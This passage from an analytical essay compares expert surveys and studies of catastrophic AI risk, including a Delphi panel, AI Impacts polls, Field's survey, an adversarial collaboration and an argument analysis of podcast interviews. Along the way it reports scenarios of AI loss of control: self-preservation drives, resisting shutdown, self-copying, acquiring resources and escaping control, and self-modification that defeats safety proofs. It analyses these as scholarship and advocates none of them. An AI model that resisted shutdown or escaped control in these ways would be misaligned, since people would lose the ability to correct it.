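Saeri and colleagues surveyed a panel of experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see what the others answered and why, and may then change their answers. For each of 24 risks, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Assuming governments and companies take no new precautions, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was 10% or more for 18 of the risks. The highest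 were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

These figures look similar to AI Impacts' 10%, but they measure something much milder over a much shorter time. AI Impacts asked about extinction or something comparable, with no end date in its general question. Saeri and colleagues counted 100 billion dollars in losses as a catastrophe. They first set the threshold at 10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some AI risks already cost more than that every year. If a panellist added up losses over five years, a kind of fraud that costs 10 billion dollars a year would reach half the new threshold without growing. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that used far higher thresholds, 800 million deaths in one case. Those forecasts for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

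NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* also misreads the panel's figures. It reports that more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years, but Saeri and colleagues asked only about each risk separately, and they warn against inferring an overall probability. The overall figure depends on how much the risks overlap. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If the 18 were different names for the same event, the chance would be 10%. The true figure is presumably in between, since an engineered pandemic could count under several headings. But the overall chance can't be lower than that of the most likely single risk, so the panel's averages imply at least 21.5%, more than twice NDTV's figure.

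### Concern depends on what else is on the list

Experts agree most about priority when they don't have to say which other research should lose funding, as in the AI Impacts and Field surveys. According to Portfolio, 72% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted more AI safety research, or much more. Among Field's respondents, 77% (78% in his abstract) wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

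Field's respondents were more divided over comparative statements about the danger. Forty-three percent called the risks overstated, and 42% thought that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that AGI was too far away to worry about.

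That isn't a contradiction if they were thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, as some of the written comments suggest. Field asked what people most often get wrong about catastrophic risk. One respondent answered that the most pressing risk at present is "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than evil AI. Another thought that the danger comes from slowly accumulating harms, such as fake news and rising inequality, and that people mistakenly blame rogue AI. Both could agree with the statement about researchers' concern, and so could someone who fears a system that resists shutdown. The 77% may well be an incompletely theorized agreement, but the comments are only a hint because Field didn't ask people to explain their ratings.

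Saeri and colleagues made their panellists choose. Each of them named the three risks that concerned them most, and the answers scattered.

| Risk | Share of panellists who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the panellists had picked at random, each of the 24 risks would have been picked by 12.5% of them. The most frequently picked risk got only about twice that, and nearly three quarters of the panel left it out. The severity ratings don't single out one risk either. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages for the five risks rated most severe ran from 3.44 to 3.49.

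The two rankings also differ on overreliance on AI and unsafe use, which came eighth among the panel's top concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that panellists may have picked risks that are vivid to outsiders, because they chose their top concerns from the whole list but rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. Alternatively, they suggest, panellists may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well.

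AI Impacts asked researchers how concerned they were about various scenarios over the next thirty years, and they could express concern about as many as they liked. Portfolio reports the share who were substantially or extremely concerned about each one. The highest was 83%, for AI that makes it easier to spread false information such as deepfakes, followed by 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The share was between 69% and 72% for dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and growing inequality. It was 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals and 43% for an AI that causes a catastrophe.

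The researchers therefore worried most about things that have already started to happen. This result also seems hard to reconcile with the probabilities they gave. If the same people answered both questions, at least 8% of them gave extinction or something similar a chance of 10% or more and yet weren't substantially concerned about an AI that causes a catastrophe. Some may expect the disaster after the thirty years. Others may have given a number because they were asked for one, without feeling that it committed them to much.

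Portfolio also mentions a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. This figure isn't directly comparable with AI Impacts' results, because an open question records what comes to mind first. A researcher who worries daily about bias in hiring software might still rate extinction as a serious concern when it appears on a list. But the 3% figure is good evidence that extinction doesn't dominate researchers' thinking about AI.

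### Two pictures of what AI is

Field came closest to asking about a mechanism, because several of his statements assert or deny a step in the usual account of how people could lose control of AI. Among his respondents, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. But 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, and 35% that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Only 27% thought that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI.

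The averages for different groups show roughly where the account divides them (5 means strong agreement and 3 is neutral).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

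All three groups lean towards expecting the drives. Safety researchers almost unanimously reject the idea that people can always switch a misbehaving system off, while the others are close to neutral. On these numbers, the groups differ less about whether an AI system would want to resist people than about whether it could succeed. The result is appealing because it identifies a specific point of disagreement, but it rests on very few people. Every average published for the safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them. Most had taken part in the fellowship programme where Field did the study.

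Field found that the answers cluster into two views. People with what he calls the "controllable tool" view thought that future AIs will be mere tools, and they also tended to believe that people can turn off a misbehaving AI, to find the risks overstated and to want AGI sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view tended to expect AIs to have self-preservation drives, to worry more about catastrophe and to prefer caution. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and those who wanted nobody ever to build it averaged 1.8.

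Any belief about the mechanism is logically compatible with many views of priority and remedy, but these experts' beliefs about the three often went together. It isn't clear which belief comes first. Someone might support fast development because they think the off switch is reliable, or think the off switch is reliable because they already support fast development.

Field favours another explanation, which is that sceptics often don't know the arguments. He asked how well people knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being shut down. According to his text, 21% knew the term well or fairly well. His table of results shows that 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the remaining 16% presumably knew a little about it. So at least 37% had heard of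 it, and more if any of the 63% had only heard of it. His abstract understates this when it says that only 21% had heard of the term.

At least 14% of respondents accepted part of the idea without having studied the argument for it. In the sample, 51% expected self-preservation drives, but at most 37% knew more than the term itself (again assuming everyone answered both questions). These respondents may have got the idea from films or worked it out for themselves.

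Unfamiliarity with safety concepts explains little of the disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The difference was more striking for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew the concept thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the causation may run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Recruiting safety researchers through a fellowship would also produce such a correlation, because they know the terms and worry about the risks.

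Field also tested whether a short reading would change people's minds. He randomly assigned each respondent an excerpt from Stuart Russell on AI's goals, an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the dramatic scenario had about the same effect as the magazine article. Field takes this as evidence that the two views are robust. However, only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so he would have missed anything but a large effect. A few minutes of reading is also a weak test of whether learning more about the field would change people's views.

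Saeri and colleagues' panel and AI Impacts' respondents judged hazards and scenarios without setting out the steps that lead to harm. Saeri and colleagues' highest-rated risk, dangerous capabilities, covers misuse, misalignment and accident, so panellists who feared any one of these could assign probability to it. AI misalignment was also rated separately, at about 17%. The nine imaginary experts' figures were similarly higher for the danger as a whole than for any one cause, although in Saeri and colleagues' panel different people rated different risks. Respondents to other surveys were asked directly which scenario is most likely. In the Cybernews poll, most researchers saw the major risks in how people use AI and in its effects on society, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

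### Who should act, and what "pragmatic" means

Delphi studies often aim for consensus, so they need a rule for when it has been reached. Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% to be exactly on it. They applied this rule only to ratings of how vulnerable each group is to each risk and how responsible each group is for addressing it. They didn't apply it to the probabilities of catastrophe, for which each panellist spread probability over five levels of harm instead of choosing a single point. The headline figure of 18 risks is therefore based on averages, not consensus, and Saeri and colleagues write that the panellists diverged sharply over how much probability to give the catastrophic level.

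The panel did reach consensus on responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI got a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk, and the answers met the consensus rule for most of them. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. Users and the wider public, whom the panel considered the most vulnerable, mostly scored 2 or 3. One panellist compared AI to social media, where individuals share false information but the platforms are the best place to intervene.

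The panel agreed more often at the ends of the scale than in the middle. Among the vulnerability ratings, 81% of those with a median of 5 met the consensus rule, but only 14% of those with a median of 3. The scale itself may explain some of this difference. If the median is 5, at least half the panel chose 5, which is close to the 60% the rule requires. With a median of 3, the share who chose 3 can be much smaller. The other half of the rule favors a median of 3, because 2, 3 and 4 all lie within a point of 3, while only 4 and 5 lie within a point of 5.

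Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked panellists for one rating. A panellist could therefore give developers a 5 because they think developers cause the danger, or merely because they think only developers have the skills to fix it. These two views suggest different remedies. If developers cause the danger, making them pay for the damage might be enough to change their behaviour, but if they are just the best engineers available, governments might do better to fund their safety work.

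This agreement covers only who should act, which is one of the three parts of a remedy. That may be the easiest part to agree on when people disagree about mechanisms, because a developer built the model whether a terrorist asks it for help or it escapes. Saeri and colleagues point out that safeguards at the developer level can reduce many risks at once.

The panel also rated every risk again on the assumption that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce it. The expected severity of all 24 risks fell. The chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities dropped from 21.5% to 12%, and from weapons and cyberattacks by a similar amount. The chance from competition between developers fell proportionally more, from 16.6% to about 7%. The chance of catastrophe stayed above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and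 cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization.

So the panel as a whole expected mitigation to help but still leave a lot of danger. But Saeri and colleagues described the efforts in only one sentence, because they feared that something more specific, such as a percentage of national income, would anchor people on a number whose practical meaning was unclear. They acknowledge that panellists may have imagined different policies. If one was thinking of compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA and another of a licence for training large models, each could expect a fall of about nine points from their own policy and none from the other's, and the averages would look the same as if both supported both policies.

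The size of the fall also doesn't show which risks are easiest to reduce. The panel may have thought some risks easier to tackle or known of precautions already under way, and a risk that starts at 21% has more room to fall than one that starts at 8%. Saeri and colleagues say their design can't separate these explanations. They didn't ask which measures work, which ones people should adopt, or what they would cost, and they recommend a separate Delphi study to answer those questions.

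AI Impacts asked a broad policy question about which global pace of AI development would make researchers most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%. If the same people had answered the question about extinction, at least 17% would have given a catastrophe a 10% chance or more and still not chosen a slower pace. A researcher might give both answers because they think that speed makes no difference to the danger, that the benefits are worth the risk, or that a slowdown would only help less careful developers.

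According to Playtech, nearly 40% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. The AI Impacts figure was 34%, and the events of the two years between the polls might have been expected to produce a larger difference. However, the polls asked different questions, and the 103 people Cybernews polled are too few to show a change this small. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points.

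### Who answered, and what the wording did

All three surveys include only people who chose to answer, and that choice may be related to what they think about AI. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Of the respondents, 51% gave extinction a chance of 10% or more. If only 30% of the researchers who didn't reply would have done so, the figure for everybody invited would be 32%. If they thought like the respondents, it would still be 51%. We can't tell from the replies which is right.

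Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tested for nonresponse bias in the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, by comparing how different groups responded (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). This comparison can show whether, for instance, one country's researchers are missing, but not whether people ignored the invitation because they find talk of AI catastrophe silly or are tired of it.

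The direction of the bias isn't obvious. Field worried that people interested in safety were more likely to answer him. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that surveys may instead attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. But researchers who expect AI to become very powerful soon might also give a higher probability of disaster, so even optimists could push the estimate up. AI Impacts thinks staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in its sample, because these companies now publish less in the venues it recruits from.

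Saeri and colleagues' panel is a more extreme case of selection, partly by design. They defined an expert as someone with substantial knowledge of identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI, which describes people who have chosen to work on AI's dangers. They invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 took part. The other 109 panellists nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks. Panellists rated severity only for the risks in which they claimed expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, and people who study deepfakes, for example, helped rate the severity of deepfakes. Saeri and colleagues accept that their panel may be more worried than experts in general, and note that specialists in a field have often given extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting.

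The process itself may also have produced some agreement. The researchers showed panellists histograms of everybody's ratings between rounds and filled in their earlier answers for them. Seeing the histograms could draw people towards the majority, while the pre-filled answers made it easier to change nothing. About a fifth of the panel left before the end, and if those who left were the ones who disagreed, the remaining panel would look more united than the original.

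A survey can also create the impression of agreement by dropping people who won't give a number. The median of Svenska Dagbladet's poll, for example, would leave out the Nordic researchers who said too little was known to make an estimate. Omni reports that the most alarmed answers in that poll came from the three mathematics professors, all at Chalmers in Gothenburg. They may have reached their views independently, or they may have influenced one another.

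Survey answers can depend heavily on how a question is worded. AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2042. When it asked the same about people being able to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. It's hard to see which occupation would be left if machines did every task better and more cheaply, yet the two dates are 56 years apart. Portfolio reports that the researchers at AI Impacts aren't sure why, though differences in definition and phrasing may explain some of the gap. A question about extinction is at least as hard to think about, so its answers could easily depend on phrasing just as much.

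Trends over time are probably more reliable than any single figure, since a misleading question should mislead people in much the same way each time. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all its questions were the same as in 2016 and 2022, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that in 2023 it began inviting authors from six venues instead of two. The predicted date for machines that can do every task moved from 2059 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round, the largest jump in the series. Part of that jump is probably a real change of opinion, since ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, but nobody can say how much of it comes from asking different people. The venues did not change between 2023 and 2024, when the median estimate of extinction risk rose, though the response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

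AI Impacts criticizes the methods of other surveys, including one by O'Donovan and colleagues that seems to be the one in which 3% of respondents named existential risk. It objects that this survey had a 4% response rate and reported no effort to reduce or measure bias from people who didn't respond. The criticism seems fair, though AI Impacts is comparing a rival's survey with its own.

Agreement can also spread through the surveys themselves. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that 241 AI models from 33 developers gave a median answer of 10% to AI Impacts' question, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts' answers vary far more. According to the study, the models are probably echoing their training data, which includes published polls of experts, and their developers' choices, so they shouldn't be counted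 as 241 more experts who agree. But AI researchers read the same polls, and some who answer "10%" in the next survey may partly be remembering the last one.

| Study | Possibility | Priority | Mechanism | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field: 111 respondents | No question about probability | 77% want researchers to be concerned; 43% call the risks overstated | Single steps only: 51% expect self-preservation drives, 35% trust the off switch | Little agreement on when to build AGI |
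| Saeri and colleagues: 272 experts | 18 of 24 risks at 10% or more by 2030, with a low bar for catastrophe | No risk in the top three of more than 26.8% | No question about causal steps; some categories combine several causes | Consensus on who is responsible, but no question about which measures work |
| AI Impacts, as reported by Portfolio: 1,580 respondents | Median of 10% for extinction or similar | 72% want more safety research; concern ranges from 83% to 43% by scenario | Scenarios rated without causal steps | Split on pace: 34% faster, 29% as now, 34% slower |

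## Where opposing experts part ways on how catastrophe would happen

Field's survey suggested that safety researchers and other AI experts may disagree about the off switch, but ratings of one-line statements don't show the reasoning behind them. Finding where two experts diverge requires tracing each one's reasoning from its starting points to its conclusion. One research team did this by having opponents argue with each other for eight weeks. Another used language models to analyze what opponents had already said in public.

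### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century. The experts thought extinction much more likely, and neither group persuaded the other much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the smaller study that the institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out why.

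The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts in the subject, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, and through staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters and two were experts in the subject. Both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. They tried to find out what they disagreed about and which future events would change their minds, a format known as adversarial collaboration.

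The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the human population stays below a million or the world economy stays below a trillion dollars a year. This threshold is much higher than the one Saeri and colleagues set.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
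| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |

The gap between the groups narrowed by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned participants lowered their estimates. But three of the six who did so credited the attention AI had started getting from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than anything the sceptics had told them. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate was still 167 times the sceptics'.

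Scholars in other fields who have worked with their opponents also rarely give up their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of these scholars reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. They could run studies together, but nobody can test by experiment what will happen by 2100.

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides disagreed because they had failed to listen to each other. Participants each spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, and both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well. The concerned participants did spend less than half as much time as the sceptics, though they presumably already knew more of the arguments.

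### Which events would change their minds

Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would shift their risk estimates for 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly good crux with a participant who puts the risk at 25%. There is a 20% chance that a certain event happens, which would lower the participant's estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two estimates average 25%, as they should for someone who reasons consistently. At least half the participants in each group had a crux roughly as informative as this one.

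Even so, the answers would do little to narrow the disagreement between the groups. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant was 22.7 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink it to about 21.5 points, roughly 95% of its original size.

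That question appealed to both sides for different reasons. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration of the danger seriously. The concerned participants would worry somewhat less if years of progress went by without such abilities appearing. Laboratory experiments have since shown some of these abilities but not others, so either side could cite the results.

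On most other questions, events that would change one group's views would barely affect the other's. Progress in aligning AI with what people intend mattered most to the concerned participants, while the sceptics gave most weight to lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. The much-discussed near-term economic effects of AI would do little to change participants' views.

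For both groups, a very informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly reasonable, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence. This reliance on peers also suggests that the 22 estimates weren't independent.

### Four steps and a question of timing

Since short-term expectations explained so little, Rosenberg and colleagues looked at longer-term ones. They identified four disagreements that drive much of the gap:

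- how long it will take for AI to surpass humans by far in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

These are roughly the steps of a loss-of-control story, and differences at each step multiply, as they do for the International AI Safety Report's three conditions. Estimates as far apart as 20% and 0.12% can result from a difference of only about a factor of 3.6 at each of the four steps, so neither side would have to think any single step absurd.

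As the table above shows, the groups agreed that very intelligent AI is coming. Some sceptics doubted that intelligence alone would be enough to cause a catastrophe, because an AI would also need physical abilities to do severe harm, and because a "long tail" of tasks might still require people.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. The two groups gave similar chances of at least one of several very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, but the concerned participants expected the danger mostly before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. This is real agreement, but it is looser than it seems because the outcomes ranged from extinction to the loss of half the population to average well-being below 4 out of 10, and they could come from misalignment, accidents or misuse. Like the nine invented experts, the two groups agree that catastrophe is possible, but not necessarily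 on how it would happen.

The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, which they took as a warning about what a more intelligent species does to a less intelligent one. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help with forecasting. This makes it harder to settle the mechanism by writing it out in detail, because each added step makes the account easier to criticise and gives sceptics of long arguments another reason to discount it.

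Some of the sceptics still took the danger seriously. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same policies. So a few people on opposite sides may have agreed on priority without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe was or how it would happen.

The institute chose participants for their disagreement, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided the field is. The AI specialists' opponents were also mostly professional generalists, which may explain why the two sides weighed theory and historical base rates so differently. A version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 with "the limits of adversarial collaboration" in its title.

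### Taking interviews apart

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) was done without the opponents' cooperation, using nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, often with AI researchers and executives.

Language models summarised what each guest had said about the effects of AI, then extracted each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and sorted the premises into five types. They also added premises that a guest seemed to rely on but didn't state. For instance, Roman Yampolskiy argued that permanent control of AI would require perfect software, but didn't say that nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. The models added at least one such premise for 76% of the conclusions.

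The models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except where both came from the same person, and had the models judge whether a single speaker could consistently hold both. The models judged 82% of the 9,182 pairs inconsistent, then looked for the premises that clashed. They marked a clash as a "root" if it didn't depend on any other, and as derivative if it would disappear once the two speakers had settled a root clash.

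| Type of premise | Example from the interviews | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Well-behaved AIs can stop rogue ones (LeCun) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | Perpetual motion machines are impossible (Yampolskiy) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof (Marc Andreessen, an investor) | 16.6% | 11.1% |
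| Definition | Permanent control of superintelligence amounts to a "perpetual safety machine" (Yampolskiy) | 5.5% | 4.0% |

The last two columns would match if disagreements fell on premises at random. Forecasts cause disagreement more than twice as often as they would at random, and causal claims about 1.4 times as often. Together they make up two thirds of the roots. Facts about the present cause half as much disagreement as expected, partly because people cite many facts that nobody disputes, such as the laws of thermodynamics.

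Values account for 16.1% of all disagreements, almost exactly their share of the premises, and fall short of that share only among the roots. So Koçak and colleagues' statement that their conclusions hold whether they count only roots or all disagreements isn't quite right for values. The most likely explanation is that people disagree over values about as often as one would expect, but many of these disagreements follow from others. For example, two people who disagree about whether AI could kill everyone will probably also disagree about whether it's responsible to keep building it.

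The method can detect deeper conflicts over values. In the same podcast's debate about AI companions, values made up 30% of the roots. Eugenia Kuyda, who defended such companions, said that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements, but he doubted that comfort from an artificial partner is the right benefit to measure.

### LeCun against Yampolskiy

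LeCun concluded in his interview that people overstate the catastrophic risks and can manage them by developing AI gradually. He expects AI to become about as smart as a cat first and to improve from there, with engineers adding safeguards along the way, much as they refined the turbojet over decades. Because several developers will be building AI at the same time, he thinks people can use good systems against any that go rogue. He also sees little reason for anyone to give machines the desire to dominate that social animals evolved. He says that language models give no meaningful help with biological weapons, and that everyone will have an AI assistant that filters out manipulative messages.

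Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. He compared the task to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. A system that can rewrite itself could store parts of its code elsewhere, which would invalidate any earlier proof of its safety. Most importantly, nobody could correct a mistake that wiped out humanity.

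The models found seven clashes between these arguments and identified three as roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (a forecast)
- whether good AI systems could make a disaster recoverable (a causal claim)
- whether the history of countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that can happen only once (classed as a fact)

They traced the other four disagreements to the one about gradual progress. Those four were about whether engineers can add safeguards step by step, whether anyone can make AI obey reliably, whether better systems are safer, and whether AI resembles a turbojet or a perpetual motion machine.

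That last step is doubtful. The two forecasts don't really conflict, because AI could improve gradually and still eventually learn to rewrite itself. If LeCun persuaded Yampolskiy that progress will be slow, Yampolskiy would still want software that works perfectly for a century, and the four supposedly derivative disagreements would remain. The other two root disagreements also look like one, because both rest on Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance.

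The models may also omit a difference in values. LeCun says the risk is manageable, and Yampolskiy says that safety can't be guaranteed. Someone could believe both, as most people do about flying. Two people who both consider extinction unacceptable could still disagree about how much risk of it to accept, and that is partly a question of values. Koçak and colleagues say that the two men's disagreement is "not a clash of values", but they infer that from what the men said, and neither seems to have said how much risk he would tolerate.

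Still, the comparison turns a vague quarrel between optimist and pessimist into questions people can study, such as whether one AI system could stop another in time. Some of LeCun's supporting claims can be tested too. For example, the more recent uplift study counts against his claim that language models give no meaningful help with biological weapons.

### What the numbers can bear

Fridman chooses his guests, and they aren't all experts on AI. In one of the catalogue's causal accounts, sexual devices with built-in AI make men unnecessary, as a step towards machines taking over. Some interviews date from 2018, long before the systems that people now worry about. Opponents who never met also had no chance to clear up a misunderstanding.

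Two doctoral students checked 200 of the chains of reasoning that the models had extracted from 30 guests' summaries, and accepted 196 without reservation. This is reassuring, but language models had also written the summaries that the students used for comparison. The students checked only the extraction of arguments, and the percentages for root disagreements also depend on later steps. When two models independently compared the same pair of existential risk arguments, both found the conflict that ended up in the results 74% of the time, and they located it in the same place only 60% of the time. A third model made the final decision.

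The study also covers only the reasoning people express in public. Rosenberg and colleagues' participants would pay close attention to whether their peers changed their minds, but people rarely say on podcasts that they believe something because their friends do.

The five types have no separate category for disagreements about what counts as good evidence. Koçak and colleagues put some of these under values, which they acknowledge is a limitation. For example, Andreessen complained that the arguments for existential risk made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, are unfalsifiable. Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics similarly resisted long theoretical arguments, so standards of evidence may be one of the most important differences between the camps.

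Koçak and colleagues point out that both studies traced the dispute to causes and forecasts, not morals. Rosenberg and colleagues' study was a weaker test of whether moral values drive the dispute than it might appear, because none of its four hypotheses singled them out. But the two studies' methods have very different flaws, so it would be odd if both had missed a large moral conflict.

### Disagreement among the worried

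The pessimists in the interviews gave different accounts of how catastrophe would happen. Koçak and colleagues had the models group each side's arguments by causal path, treating one speaker's line of reasoning as one argument. The grouping produced 32 pessimistic mechanisms.

| Pessimistic mechanism | Chains |
|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no room for humans | 14 |
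| Powerful technologies, including AI, outgrow people's ability to handle them | 11 |
| AI improves or copies itself and escapes control | 10 |
| AI progress outpaces safety work | 9 |
| A few organisations or states use AI to control everyone else | 7 |
| AI makes humans obsolete and succeeds them | 7 |

The pessimists' most common mechanism for catastrophe appears in only 14 chains of argument, against 106 pessimistic conclusions, and 13 of the 32 mechanisms rest on a single chain. The optimists' arguments are just as varied. Their most common one, that nobody has a credible near-term path to superintelligence, appears in 10 chains against 87 conclusions. If variety alone discredits the pessimists, it discredits the optimists too. The optimists arguably need more agreement, since one working mechanism is enough for a catastrophe, while safety requires that all of them fail. For example,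 the argument that AI has no desire to dominate doesn't address the risk of a government using AI to dominate.

The catalogue exaggerates the variety in places, because a few of its entries, such as the one about researchers being too complacent, don't explain how a catastrophe would happen. It also hides some variety. Eight speakers argued that the danger to civilisation comes from people misusing AI, not from AI acting on its own, and the models classified them as optimists about existential risk. These speakers may be quite worried but reject one particular mechanism.

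An older survey, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), asked the question more directly. It went to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. Because the question assumes a catastrophe, the answers concern only how it happened.

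The options were five scenarios and "other." In one scenario, a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. In another, many AI systems that learned during training to seek influence fail together. In a third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the things people care about, and people gradually lose control of the future. The remaining two were a war that AI made worse and deliberate misuse of AI.

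The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other", which often meant unpublished scenarios. Few respondents considered the scenarios about equally likely, even though the medians were similar. Almost two thirds of respondents gave at least three of the options a probability of 10% or less, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

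Clarke and colleagues found that answers typically differed from the average by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. The difference would have been about 28 points if the respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different option, so the researchers were between a third and two thirds of the way to complete polarisation. Unlike the nine invented experts, they were unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0, for answers picked at random, to 6.

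The survey has serious flaws, which Clarke and colleagues acknowledge. Respondents were supposed to divide their probability among the scenarios, but the scenarios overlapped. The definition of catastrophe was so broad that it covered a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented had one been built, which respondents may not have realised. The survey records what a small community thought six years ago. Views were already changing then, as 69% said they had become less convinced of the single hostile AI scenario since they entered the field.

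### Do the different stories share a core?

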